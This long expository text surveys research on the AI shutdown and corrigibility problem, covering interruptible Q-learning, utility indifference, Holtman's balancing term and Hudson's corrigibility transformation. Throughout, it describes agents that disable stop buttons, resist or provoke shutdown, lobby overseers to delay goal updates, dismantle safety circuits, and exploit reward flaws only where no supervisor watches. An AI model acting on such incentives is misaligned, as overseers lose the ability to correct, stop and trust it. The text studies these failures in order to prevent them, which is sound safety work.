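Agents of this kind could directly represent changes to themselves that AIXI can't, such as a falling anvil or an operator's command changing how they act from noon onwards. They would therefore avoid the ignorant agent's blindness to damage. But if they choose whatever leads to the most reward by their present standard, they calculate as the realistic agent does, and they have a reason to prevent their own shutdown when they accurately predict it.

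## Can recording actions differently separate corrections from damage?

Langlois and Everitt observe that Q-learning can behave correctly around both the off switch and the whisky if designers can choose, for each kind of interference, whether it counts as a change of action or as an effect of the environment. Designers set this through which action the program records, so they can leave the learner itself unchanged.

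### Two ways to log the same stop

Suppose the policy picks action d in state s, and the machine executes action a with probability f(a | s, d). If the log records the executed action, Q-learning updates its entry for a and ignores the interference.

If the log holds the intended action, Q-learning updates its entry for d instead. That entry averages over everything the machine did when the policy picked d, so the reward it reflects is

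Σ f(a | s, d) · R(s, a), summed over all actions a,

and the next state varies in the same way. The interference is now part of what happens after d. Q-learning still uses the highest value in the next state, but all the values it compares include the losses. The recomputing version of AIXI learns about corrupted actions in the same way.

In the example with three routes to a goal worth 50, people stop the robot half the time on route 1, acid stops its motor half the time on route 2, and route 3 disables the stop button. Suppose the log records the executed action when people stop the robot and the intended action when acid stops the motor. In the supervised zone, every entry for "drive" leads to the goal, so driving is worth 50 and route 1 is worth 50 − 2 = 48. In the acid, only half the entries for "drive" lead to the goal, so driving is worth 25 and route 2 is worth 25 − 1 = 24. Route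 3 is still worth 46, so the robot takes route 1, as its owners want.

Choosing which action to record helps only with learners that ignore interference when the log holds executed actions, such as Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa. Sarsa values each zone at 25 either way. If the log holds executed actions, Sarsa averages over "drive" and "halt", and if it holds intended actions, "drive" is itself worth 25. Evolution strategies uses only total reward, which doesn't depend on the log.

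Damage to the exploration rate needs more care. Q-learning learns about actions it doesn't currently prefer by trying them at random, so the log has to record those random moves as the actions taken. If it recorded the preferred move every time, the value estimates for the other actions would never change. In the whisky world of Leike and colleagues, the exploration rate was 0.2 before the drink and 0.9 after it. To make Q-learning count the harm, a program would have to log some of the drunk agent's random moves as exploration and the rest as failed attempts at other actions. Langlois and Everitt's version of the whisky makes this easier, because the drink interferes only after the policy has chosen, and ordinary exploration is already part of that choice.

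### Labelling each stop

The robot could not learn from its experience alone which hazard to ignore. The choice of log entry supplies that information, but the program has to make the choice at every stop, so it needs a way to identify who or what caused each stop.

A sensible default is to log the intended action, and to log the executed action only when an authenticated stop signal arrives. Q-learning then treats unforeseen damage as a consequence of the intended action and can learn to avoid it. If the program instead logged the executed action unless it recognised a fault, Q-learning would ignore any kind of damage the designers hadn't listed.

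Even the better default sometimes misclassifies an event. If a bystander with no transmitter drags the robot away from a child, the log records this as a result of driving there, and the robot learns to avoid such people. If acid leaks into the stop circuit and triggers it, the log entries may look exactly like those from an operator's stop, and the robot learns nothing from them.

A few missing labels can bring back the original problem. Suppose the program fails to recognise a fraction e of the human stops on route 1 and logs them as failed attempts to drive. Out of 100 trips, 50 succeed and 50e count as failures, so driving is worth 50/(1 + e). Route 1 falls below 46, the value of disabling the button, once e exceeds 1/24, so a program that misses more than about 4% of the human stops would teach the robot to disable the button. The opposite mistake does much less harm in this example.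 The program could wrongly attribute up to 98% of the acid's stalls to people before the robot preferred route 2.

The method can also fail when every label is correct. Suppose an operator on route 2 can see smoke that the robot's sensors miss, and stops the robot just before each stall. The log then records "halt" for all of those trips and "drive" only for the successful ones. The robot estimates that driving through acid is worth 50 and route 2 is worth 49, so it chooses route 2. It learns less about damage the more often the operator prevents it. Orseau and Armstrong warned of a similar bias when they advised against deleting interrupted trips.

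### Stops that match no action

Logging a stop as an executed action works only if the agent has an action with the same effect. This can easily go wrong, as the off-switch world shows. Leike and colleagues describe the interruption there as forcing the agent to stay on its tile, in contrast to Orseau and Armstrong's method of overriding its action. On that description the stop is part of the environment, since the agent tries to move left but stays where it is. A Q-learning agent would take such a stop into account and press the button.

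However, their program replaced the agent's move with "up", which is why Rainbow could ignore the interruptions. Recording "up" is accurate there because a move up from that tile runs into a wall, so an agent that had chosen it would also have stayed put. On open floor, the same entry would be false, and Q-learning would learn that moving up sometimes leaves the agent where it is.

A robot whose only actions are moves in four directions therefore has no suitable action to record when a brake locks its wheels. The designers can add a "halt" action, which the robot may then also choose. A matching action is harder to find when an operator lifts the robot onto a cart and wheels it into another room.

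### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt add that an override can become a consequence of the agent's action only if no part of the policy affects it except what the policy does in the current state. They tested a case that breaks this condition, but their log recorded the executed action.

In their test, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both places. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

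All 100 training runs of each learner ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test.

| Learner | Usually enters | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

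An agent that entered reality and completed the task properly in both places would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scores higher by behaving well only where the supervisor is watching. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low reward, because they get caught, which reveals the flaw in the reward function.

Suppose the log recorded the intended action instead. As long as Q-learning exploits the flaw in simulation, almost everything it tries in reality ends with a forced abort, so all its actions there seem to be worth about −3. In simulation, exploiting the flaw is still worth 1 and completing the task 0. Q-learning would therefore go to the simulation and exploit the flaw, as Sarsa does. It would learn to stay away from the supervisor, but not that its behaviour in simulation causes the aborts, because no log entry connects that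 behaviour to them.

Even Langlois and Everitt's condition is slightly too weak for a log of single actions. In their game with inverted preferences, the override depends only on the policy in the current state, but through the policy's probabilities rather than the action drawn from them. At any given moment, all three intended actions therefore earn the same reward on average, so Q-learning can't use the log to rank them.

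Some damage has the same form. If engineers round off the weights of a neural network, the error in one state depends on weights that also determine what the network does in other states. As training changes the weights, the same intended action in the same state can start to produce different movements.

### Letting the agent carry on in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose a stop button that leaves the agent with no lost reward to record. The button switches the agent's sensors to a virtual copy of its surroundings and sends its commands to a virtual body. The real machine halts, and an operator can steer it to safety, while the agent continues its task in the simulation and receives reward for it. Riedl and Harrison also considered compensating the agent for the reward it loses during a stop, but the right amount is hard to work out.

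The simulation must produce data in the same form as the real sensors, such as realistic camera images or point clouds from depth sensors. Its physics must also match the real world's. If the task is noticeably harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to associate the button with failure and avoid it, and if the task is easier, the agent may learn to get itself stopped.

When the operator releases the button, the real robot may be far from where the agent last saw itself. Switching straight back would make the agent lose reward on the return journey, and Q-learning would count that loss against being stopped. Riedl and Harrison therefore switch back in two phases:

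1. The program copies the agent. The copy drives the real robot with a frozen policy, while the original keeps working and learning in the simulation.
2. Once the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the program deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the real robot.

The test used a small grid where a Q-learner earns 10 points for each step on a work square and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around and regularly presses a button that steers the agent away from its work. The agent can disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

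| Set-up | Reward per trial | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The theorem that Q-learning ignores interruptions applies only if the log records forced moves as the agent's own and the button sometimes fails, so the third row does not contradict it.

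In the fourth row, the agent received the full reward, although the real robot spent 263 steps away from its work. In the last row, the agent lost 209 points per trial by returning to work. It would lose only 22 by disabling the button, so it would have gained from disabling it but failed to discover this. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for other squares, the agent with immediate return disabled the button every time, while the agent with the two-phase return still left it alone.

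This method handles stops that match no action, including the one by the operator with the cart. It also simplifies the log for the robot with three routes. When people stop the robot on route 1, it still reaches the goal in simulation and receives its 50 points, so the program can log intended actions everywhere and still value the routes at 48, 24 and 46. The program still has to distinguish stops by people from damage by acid, because only a human stop should start the simulation.

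However, the simulation can hide damage. If the scan of the building misses a patch of acid, the agent can practise driving across it without harm, then use the Q-values it learned there on the real floor. The two-phase return can also hide damage, because the copy that drives the real robot back doesn't learn. If it ruins the motor on the way, no Q-value reflects the mistake.

Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that their agent can never learn to disable the button, and a grid is far easier to simulate convincingly than a warehouse. Their method also assumes that the agent can't observe or alter the circuits that switch its sensors, and they offer no guarantee of safety if it can.

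### Where the decision lies

Designers can move the line between agent and environment to suit themselves by changing how they log actions. That would be odd if the line were a fact about the machine. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments to find the line. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat on its own isn't an agent by this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone changed the heater to cool the room.

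Their example agent is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, and give the mouse time to learn this, it should switch to left.

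The mouse's choice counts as a decision about the cheese only if the mouse changes it when the cheese moves, and stops doing so when the experimenters prevent the choice from affecting where the mouse ends up.

A slip is an action modification, so a Q-learner can take the mouse's place. If its log records the direction it chose, the learner passes both tests. If the log instead records the direction it actually moved, "right" is worth 0.9 and "left" 0.1 however slippery the ice is, so the learner keeps choosing right even when this usually takes it left. With this log, the learner still changes its choice when the cheese moves, even if the ice sends it to a random side whatever it chooses. It therefore fails the second test, and by this standard its choice isn't a decision about the cheese.

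Kenton and colleagues apply their method to Langlois and Everitt's model and draw the agent's decision separately from the action that a human may override. In their diagram, the agent's policy depends on how the overrides work, because an agent that ignores them generally gets less reward. The diagram assumes that the agent chooses optimally, so it fits a reward maximiser such as evolution strategies better than it fits Q-learning that logs executed actions.

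The result of such an experiment also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the mouse includes its position but not its choice, the position counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables they know how to measure and change. For a robot, this means being able to observe both the command and the resulting movement, which is also necessary for a log that distinguishes corrections from damage.

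Once the robot is built and the variables are chosen, engineers can test whether its policy responds to an override, but they can't test whether it should, because that depends on what the owners want. The engineers settle that question when they decide what the log will record.

The definition usually applies to the training process and not to the resulting policy, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. For the same reason, which action the log records matters only while the robot is learning. If engineers freeze its policy after it has learned to take route 1, and someone later spills acid there, the robot will drive through the acid whichever action the log records.

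## Can indifference be limited to corrections?

Changing the log doesn't help with learners such as Sarsa, which count the losses from a stop either way. Designers can instead offset the loss from each correction by giving such an agent a credit equal to the value it would otherwise have collected. The agent gets no credit when damage stops it. Researchers call this method utility indifference, because a correction then leaves the agent neither better nor worse off.

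### A credit for each stop

The idea comes from a thought experiment in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). A person has a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's remedy changes the AI's utility function at a single point, so that the AI gains nothing by preventing the explosion.

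Let X be an event with two possible results, 0 and 1, where 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E₁ be those where X comes out as 1, E₀ the others, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) their average utilities. The new utility function v equals the old one, u, except in E₁, where

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over E₁ is then U(E₀), the same as if nothing had exploded. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X no longer depend on how likely the explosion is. He would prefer X to be something like a quantum measurement, which has a fixed probability. A person's decision to press a button is a harder case, because it depends on what the agent does.

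The formula also gives the right credit for the robot that can reach a goal worth 50 through a supervised zone (route 1), through acid (route 2) or by disabling the stop button (route 3). On route 1 the robot ends up with 48 if nobody stops it and −2 if someone does, so the credit for a stop is 50 and the route is worth 48 either way. The robot gets no credit in the acid, so route 2 is still worth 24. Route 3 is worth 46, so the robot takes route 1, which is worth the most.

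If the credit is c instead, route 1 is worth ½ · 48 + ½ · (c − 2), or 23 + c/2:

| Credit per human stop | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 24 | 46 | Disables the button |
| 44 | 45 | 24 | 46 | Disables the button |
| 48 | 47 | 24 | 46 | Takes route 1, but would pay up to 1 to avoid being stopped |
| 50 | 48 | 24 | 46 | Takes route 1 and has no stake in being stopped |
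| 60 | 53 | 24 | 46 | Takes route 1 and would pay up to 5 to make sure of being stopped |

If the compensation is too low by more than 4, the robot goes to the button. The margin is that large only because route 3 carries a fairly large penalty. If the penalty were 2.5 instead of 4, a shortfall of just over 1 would be enough. Any excess compensation, however small, gives the robot a reason to get itself stopped.

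The program also has to recognise human stops, as it did when choosing what to log. If it leaves more than 8% of them uncredited, the robot disables the button. The robot prefers the acid route only if the program wrongly credits more than 96% of the stalls caused by acid. The credit doesn't help a Q-learner whose log records executed actions, because that learner still values the acid route at 49.

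### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study the same balance in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work and one for shutting down, and want to combine them so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
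2. has no incentive to prevent the press;
3. has no incentive to cause the press;
4. builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Suppose that shutting down after a press earns a fixed score. The agent can give up an amount χ of its normal utility to lower the probability of a press by δ, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. Let q be the probability that nobody presses the button if the agent doesn't interfere, and v the agent's utility if it interferes and nobody presses. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will interfere if the shutdown score is below

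v − qχ/δ.

For the robot, interfering means taking route 3 instead of route 1, so v is 46, χ is 2, and both q and δ are ½. The threshold is 44. A stopped robot has already spent 2 on route 1, so that threshold corresponds to a credit of 46, as in the table.

A matching theorem shows that if the score is too high, the agent will accept a loss to have the button pressed. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) treats the problem as less serious and proposes building agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its off-button if it could reach it, and if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. That might be a good safeguard for a dangerous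 system, but a delivery robot whose score is too high would make few deliveries.

In the simplest version of the model, Soares and colleagues remove both incentives by setting the shutdown score to the highest utility available when nobody presses the button, which for the robot is 48. They prefer this kind of balance to a penalty for blocking the button, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A penalty leaves the incentive in place, so the agent still looks for ways to stay on that the penalty doesn't cover.

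### No reason to keep the button working

Balancing the two scores does not help meet the fourth requirement. Suppose the robot can dismantle its stop circuit and use a component from it to save 1 on the trip. Route 1 is then worth 49, because nobody can stop the robot, compared with 48 if it keeps the circuit and receives the correct credit. The robot dismantles the circuit because the component is useful and the circuit is worth nothing to it, not to avoid being stopped.

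Letting the agent calculate its own credit doesn't remove this problem. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, attributes the problem to a subtraction. After a press, the agent receives its score for shutting down properly plus a credit, which is the best normal score it could have had minus the best shutdown score it can now get. Suppose the best normal score is 48 and the robot scores 10 for halting safely. The credit is 48 − 10 = 38, and the total is 48. If the robot has earlier ruined its own brakes, it scores 0 for halting, but the credit rises to 48, so the total is still 48. The robot therefore acts as if halting safely didn't matter, and if it can rewrite its own program, it has no reason to keep the part that shuts it down.

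One could instead give the two goals fixed weights, such as ¾ for the normal goal if nobody presses the button and ¼ for the shutdown goal if someone does, whatever the real probability of a press. Then the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But Arbital points out that it can gain by choosing in which cases the press happens. It could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every case where nobody presses the button, and those cases get a weight of ¾.

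The robot could use the same trick on the acid. If it can send its own stop signal, it can take route 2 and commit to sending the signal whenever its motor stalls. Every trip without a signal then succeeds, so route 2 is worth 49 in the normal part of the calculation and route 1 is worth 48. The robot therefore prefers route 2, which means that making it indifferent to its button has again made it disregard the risk to its motor.

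The point at which the program calculates the credit also matters. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a credit equal to what the agent would expect to earn from the moment it reaches the place where people can press the button. This credit does not make up for anything the agent loses on the way there, so the agent may still avoid the place. For example, if route 3 reduced the robot's reward by 1 instead of 4, disabling the button would be worth 49 and route 1 only 48, even with a credit of 50. Carey suggests giving the agent what it would have earned by avoiding shutdown altogether. The robot would then need a credit of 51 to bring the stopped trip up to 49. But once the robot was in the zone, it could earn only 50 by driving on, so it would prefer to be stopped.

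### Changing the goal without a fight

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list among the aims of these methods a seamless transition from one reward function to another, in which the agent acts as if it didn't expect the change. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, builds an agent of this kind. It has a fixed outer reward function, which looks up a second one that authorised people can replace through an input terminal. When they replace an old function p with a new function i, the outer function adds a balancing term,

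V_p − V_i,

where V_p is the reward the agent could expect from then on under the old function, and V_i the reward it could expect under the new one. After the change the agent goes on to earn V_i, so with the balancing term it has V_p in total, just as if nobody had changed anything.

In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory and can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car earns 2 and an electric car 1, until people decide they no longer want petrol cars and change the reward for them to −2. Suppose there are three steps, no discounting, and an update after the first step. Without the update, the agent earns 20 at each step, for a total of 60. With the update, it earns 20 at the first step, 10 for electric cars plus a balancing term of 40 − 20 at the second, and 10 at the third, which also totals 60.

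In Holtman's simulations, the agent could also build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying people to delay the update. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbied, and with enough influence it prevented the update. With the term, it never lobbied in this test.

An earlier paper, Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), shows what happens if designers try to set the balance in advance by choosing the reward for electric cars after the change. The agent didn't lobby when that reward was 2, but it lobbied for a later change at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5.

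Wrong estimates matter much less when the agent calculates the balance itself. If the robot with three routes wrongly thinks the goal is worth 40, it also credits itself with 40 for a stop. Route 1 then seems worth 38 and route 3 seems worth 36, so the robot still leaves the button alone. The danger arises when one program sets the credit and another, with different estimates, chooses the route. Holtman proves that a learning agent can be indifferent to who controls its terminal from the moment the agent is switched on, however little it knows. This is possible because the agent plans with a learned model that is built to satisfy the proof's conditions. Holtman thinks a Q-learner with random starting values is unlikely to be indifferent from the start. Even an indifferent agent could break the terminal by accident if it knows little.

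### A narrower blindness

Holtman also proves that his agent always takes the action it would take if its current reward function would never change. The agent models the update accurately but plans as though it won't happen, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call "effective disbelief". Unlike Q-learning, it takes into account everything that would lower its reward under the current function. It would avoid the acid and look after its motor, because it needs to do both to reach its current goal. Of the designs so far, this comes closest to what the robot's owners want.

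Holtman's agent overlooks damage that will matter only after a correction. In one simulation, the equipment for electric cars breaks at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to maintain it. An agent without the balancing term does the maintenance, because it foresees that it will need the equipment. Holtman's agent skips the maintenance, and after the breakdown it can do nothing useful for the rest of the run. In another simulation, the agent can stop production to build equipment that raises its output of petrol cars from 10 to 16 per step. It does so even in the last step before the update, and never uses the new equipment.

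Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps granting a subsidy until the day the policy ends, even if its staff know that the subsidy doesn't work. He considers this blindness useful because staff who plan this way don't spend the budget lobbying to keep the policy. To restore the maintenance, he adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent loses its ability to make electric cars. The designers can add similar penalties for other goals they might want later, but they have to think of these goals in advance, as they had to think of the acid.

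The agent's indifference depends on two assumptions: the terminal passes on the function that people last uploaded, and the copy of that function inside the agent's processor affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Neither assumption gives the agent a reason to preserve the terminal. Holtman notes that the agent might take it apart for spare parts, so designers would need other measures to protect it. The agent also has no reason to keep out an intruder who wants to upload a harmful goal, because it is indifferent to who controls the terminal.

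Some lobbying can also remain. In a second version of the factory, people who see the agent ignore an update wait three steps and then destroy its equipment for petrol cars. The real agent would never ignore an update, but it has to calculate V_p for a hypothetical agent that keeps the old goal, and people would destroy that agent's equipment. This makes the credit too small, so for some intermediate levels of influence the agent lobbies to delay the update.

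In the earlier paper, Holtman claims that the agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, as long as nothing in the environment is strong enough to break the agent's safety features. The factory example with the attack suggests that an agent can meet all five and still manipulate people a little.

### Removing one causal route

Designers can cancel an effect by adding a credit to the agent's reward, or they can leave the effect out of the calculation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from the agent's action to its consequences and on to its reward. The designers mark some part of the world as delicate, meaning that the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. They then train the agent to maximise only the effect its actions have on reward along paths that avoid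 the delicate part.

For the robot, the delicate part is whether people stop it. Its choice of route affects its reward through the cost of the route, through the acid, and through the people. To remove only the last of these, the program values every route as if people stopped the robot equally often whatever it did. Suppose it assumes that they stop half of all trips:

| Route | Calculation | Value |
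|---|---|---|
| 1 (people) | ½ · 50 − 2 | 23 |
| 2 (acid) | ½ · ½ · 50 − 1 | 11.5 |
| 3 (disables button) | ½ · 50 − 4 | 21 |

Disabling the button scores 2 lower than route 1 and brings no benefit in this calculation, so the robot takes route 1. This choice hardly depends on the assumed frequency of stops. Route 1 beats route 3 by 2 at any frequency, and it beats route 2 unless people stop more than 96% of trips. A credit for each stop has to be much more exact than the assumed frequency.

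The method requires a causal model that separates human stops from everything else, and a way to estimate what would have happened to the people if the robot had acted differently. If a route through the acid also makes people more likely to step in, the program has to count the acid's effect on the motor but ignore the route's effect on whether people step in. The method also removes only the robot's incentive to influence the delicate part, so the robot may still influence it by accident. For example, if the robot's shortest path runs over the cable to the stop button, it may cut the cable even though it has no incentive to. The method therefore suits things that are hard to disturb by accident.

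### A conflict with consistent preferences

There is an argument that, for one natural definition of corrigibility, the simpler approach of giving an agent a fixed utility function over outcomes cannot make it corrigible in every situation.

Suppose a robot can end up with one of three jobs, A, B or C, and its utility depends only on which one it gets. Its owners are about to assign it a job. It can accept, or it can disable the channel they use to assign jobs and pick one itself. Accepting A is a best choice only if A is worth at least as much as B and C. If accepting must be a best choice whichever job the owners assign, all three jobs must be worth the same, which leaves the robot with no goal. If accepting must be strictly better than refusing, no utility function works, because the robot could refuse A and then pick A itself.

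The utility could also depend on whether the owners corrected the robot. Accepting a correction is then strictly better only if every job is worth more after a correction than any job is without one. But when the owners are content and plan to leave the robot alone, the same ranking gives the robot a reason to provoke a correction. An agent that neither resists nor provokes correction has to prefer being corrected when the owners plan to correct it and not being corrected when they don't, and no fixed ranking of outcomes allows both.

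Holtman's agent avoids the contradiction for two reasons. First, its balancing term depends on what the agent could otherwise have earned from its current position, so it isn't a fixed score for an outcome. (The corrigibility transformation, which rewards an agent as if it had refused the corrections it accepts, also makes reward depend on what would otherwise have happened.) Second, the agent values accepting and avoiding a correction equally, rather than strictly preferring to accept it. This tie is why a single spare component is enough to make the agent act against its own terminal.

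### Comparing only histories of the same length

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the theorem behind the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposed alternative to a tie. The theorem concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with a button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

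Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Shutdown makes a history shorter, so the agent has no preference between being shut down and carrying on. This differs from a tie, which a small bonus would break. The agent has no preference between a short history worth 10 and a long one worth 10, and still has none if the long one is worth 11 or 1,000. It does prefer 11 to 10 when the lengths are equal, so it has a reason to work well for as long as it runs.

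Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. They measured two things. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths l,

which with two possible lengths reaches its maximum of 1 when each has a probability of ½. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects in a game of each length with the most that anyone could collect in that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

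Whether these agents are also careless about accidental destruction depends on what ends a history, because Thornley's condition refers to a history's length, not the cause of its ending. Suppose the acid permanently destroys the robot, ending its run just as a human stop does. Among short histories, route 2 is worth −1 and route 1 is worth −2. Among long ones, route 2 is worth 49, route 1 48 and route 3 46. Route 2 is best at both lengths, so the robot drives through the acid, as Q-learning does.

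If the acid ruins only the motor and the robot stays switched on until the end of its shift, the failed trip is a long history with a bad result. Long histories on route 2 then average 24, which is worse than the 48 of route 1. So this kind of agent should protect a motor it will need later, but not avoid an accident that would end its run. The designers could change this by counting a history as over only when an authorised person shuts the robot down, so that a wrecked robot's history continues without reward. But the program would then have to tell a shutdown from an accident, and using length was supposed to make that unnecessary.

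Thorstad objects that training an agent for neutrality makes it forgo rewards. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary learner presses it and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained for neutrality presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered far more coins. He compares this to someone who never pays tax because they would be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would capture usefulness in the ordinary sense better than their own measure does.

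He also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. An agent that cares about what people want could take an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and it would then have no reason under the theorem to resist. This reply assumes the agent's values are already fairly good, whereas the balancing term and Thornley's condition are meant to work for agents whose values are wrong.

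The loss in Thorstad's game is limited, because with two possible lengths the neutral agent always averages at least half of the best result. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, for example, it averages 50.5. Some of the loss is also intended, since Thornley wants an agent to give up coins rather than delay its shutdown. The objection is more serious when nobody wants the run to be short. A robot that is neutral about length would give up the same coins when only a flat battery could end its run.

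## Can an agent be rewarded as if it had refused corrections it accepts?

Holtman's agent balances each correction using two predictions, one for its old goal and one for its new goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a method that needs only one prediction. The designers let the agent refuse corrections without penalty. The program then rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus if the agent accepts.

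### The reward formula

In this method every action has two parts. The base action, a, is what the agent does in the world, such as taking route 1. The other part, i, is 1 if the agent accepts any correction that arrives during the action and 0 if it refuses. If G is the original goal, the new reward is

R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ · [i = 1].

Q_G(s, a_0) is the total discounted reward under G that the agent can expect if it takes base action a in state s, refuses corrections, and continues to pursue G as well as it can. The subscript stays 0 even when the agent accepts, so accepting never lowers this term. The bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it doesn't, and δ is any positive number. The agent earns δ for being willing to accept a correction, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

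The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent picks the action with the highest reward at the current step and ignores later rewards. It still plans ahead in its task, because Q_G already includes the task's future rewards. If the agent also added up its later rewards under the new goal, it would lose them all in a shutdown and so have a reason to avoid one. It could also gain by taking longer than necessary, since every extra step would earn another δ.

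The three-route example shows what each part of the construction does. People may stop the robot on route 1, acid may stop it on route 2, and taking route 3 disables the stop button.

| Stage | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal, no way to refuse | 23 | 24 | 46 | Disable the button |
| Original goal, refusing is free | 48 if it refuses, 23 if it accepts | 24 | 46 | Take route 1 and refuse to stop |
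| Accepting scores the same as refusing | 48 | 24 | 46 | Take route 1, with no preference about stopping |
| Bonus for accepting | 48 + δ | 24 + δ | 46 + δ | Take route 1 and stop when asked |

Once the robot can refuse without losing reward, it has no reason to lose an extra 2 units of reward by disabling the button. The last two stages then remove its reason to refuse.

Route 2 stays at 24 throughout because the robot can't refuse the acid. The prediction includes every cause of lost reward except corrections the robot could have refused. The robot therefore ignores people and avoids the acid, as its owners want.

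Sometimes accepting a correction would serve the original goal better than refusing it, for instance if the update also gave the robot a better motor. For such cases, Hudson replaces Q_G(s, a_0) with the larger of the predictions for refusing and accepting.

### Designated channels as part of the model

The designers have to specify which changes the agent may refuse. Hudson's model includes the agent's goal in the state, so events can change that goal, and treats a shutdown as one kind of goal change. A function τ assigns each state 1 if a correction came through a designated channel during the last action, and 0 otherwise. A similar function, τ_u, records whether the correction took effect.

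These functions allow a precise test of whether a goal is corrigible. The test alters the real environment so that, in some set of states, corrections through designated channels don't change the agent's goal. The goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same whichever set of states is chosen. When the robot has no option to refuse, its original goal fails, because its best choice is route 3 when stops work and route 1 when they don't. The transformed goal passes, because route 1 is best in both cases.

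The test does not cover other channels. A corrigible agent may resist a hacker who rewrites its goal through a security hole, and it will do so if the new goal would lower its predicted reward.

### What Hudson proves

The main theorem is that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the agent has. Delivering crates is a basic goal, but it would no longer be basic if it also included always wanting to deliver crates.

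By the same theorem, the transformation does not reduce performance under one further condition. The same action must have the same consequences whichever goal the agent has, apart from effects on the goal itself. The transformed agent can then take the same base actions as the original one, and it collects as much reward under G up to the first request for a correction. A related result shows that no other corrigible goal would do better by the original standard if corrections never changed the agent's goal.

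The condition fails if people treat an agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects the difference in treatment to favour the transformed agent, since people are likely to cooperate more readily with a machine they can correct.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance. Hudson's theorem describes an exception, but it compares the best possible policies. It doesn't account for the possibly considerable resources needed to train an agent to predict what would happen if it refused.

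**Overrides during an action.** Suppose an operator stops the robot while it is lifting a crate. If its reward depended on whether the crate went up, the robot would have a reason to avoid the operator before lifting anything. Hudson's reward depends only on the state and the chosen action, so the program can issue it before the action begins, and a later override can't change it. Hudson proves that the transformed goal never gives the agent a reason to avoid such overrides. The paper also proves a partial converse. If the agent always has another action available that differs mainly in making an override more likely, only goals with this kind of reward never give it a reason to avoid overrides during an action.

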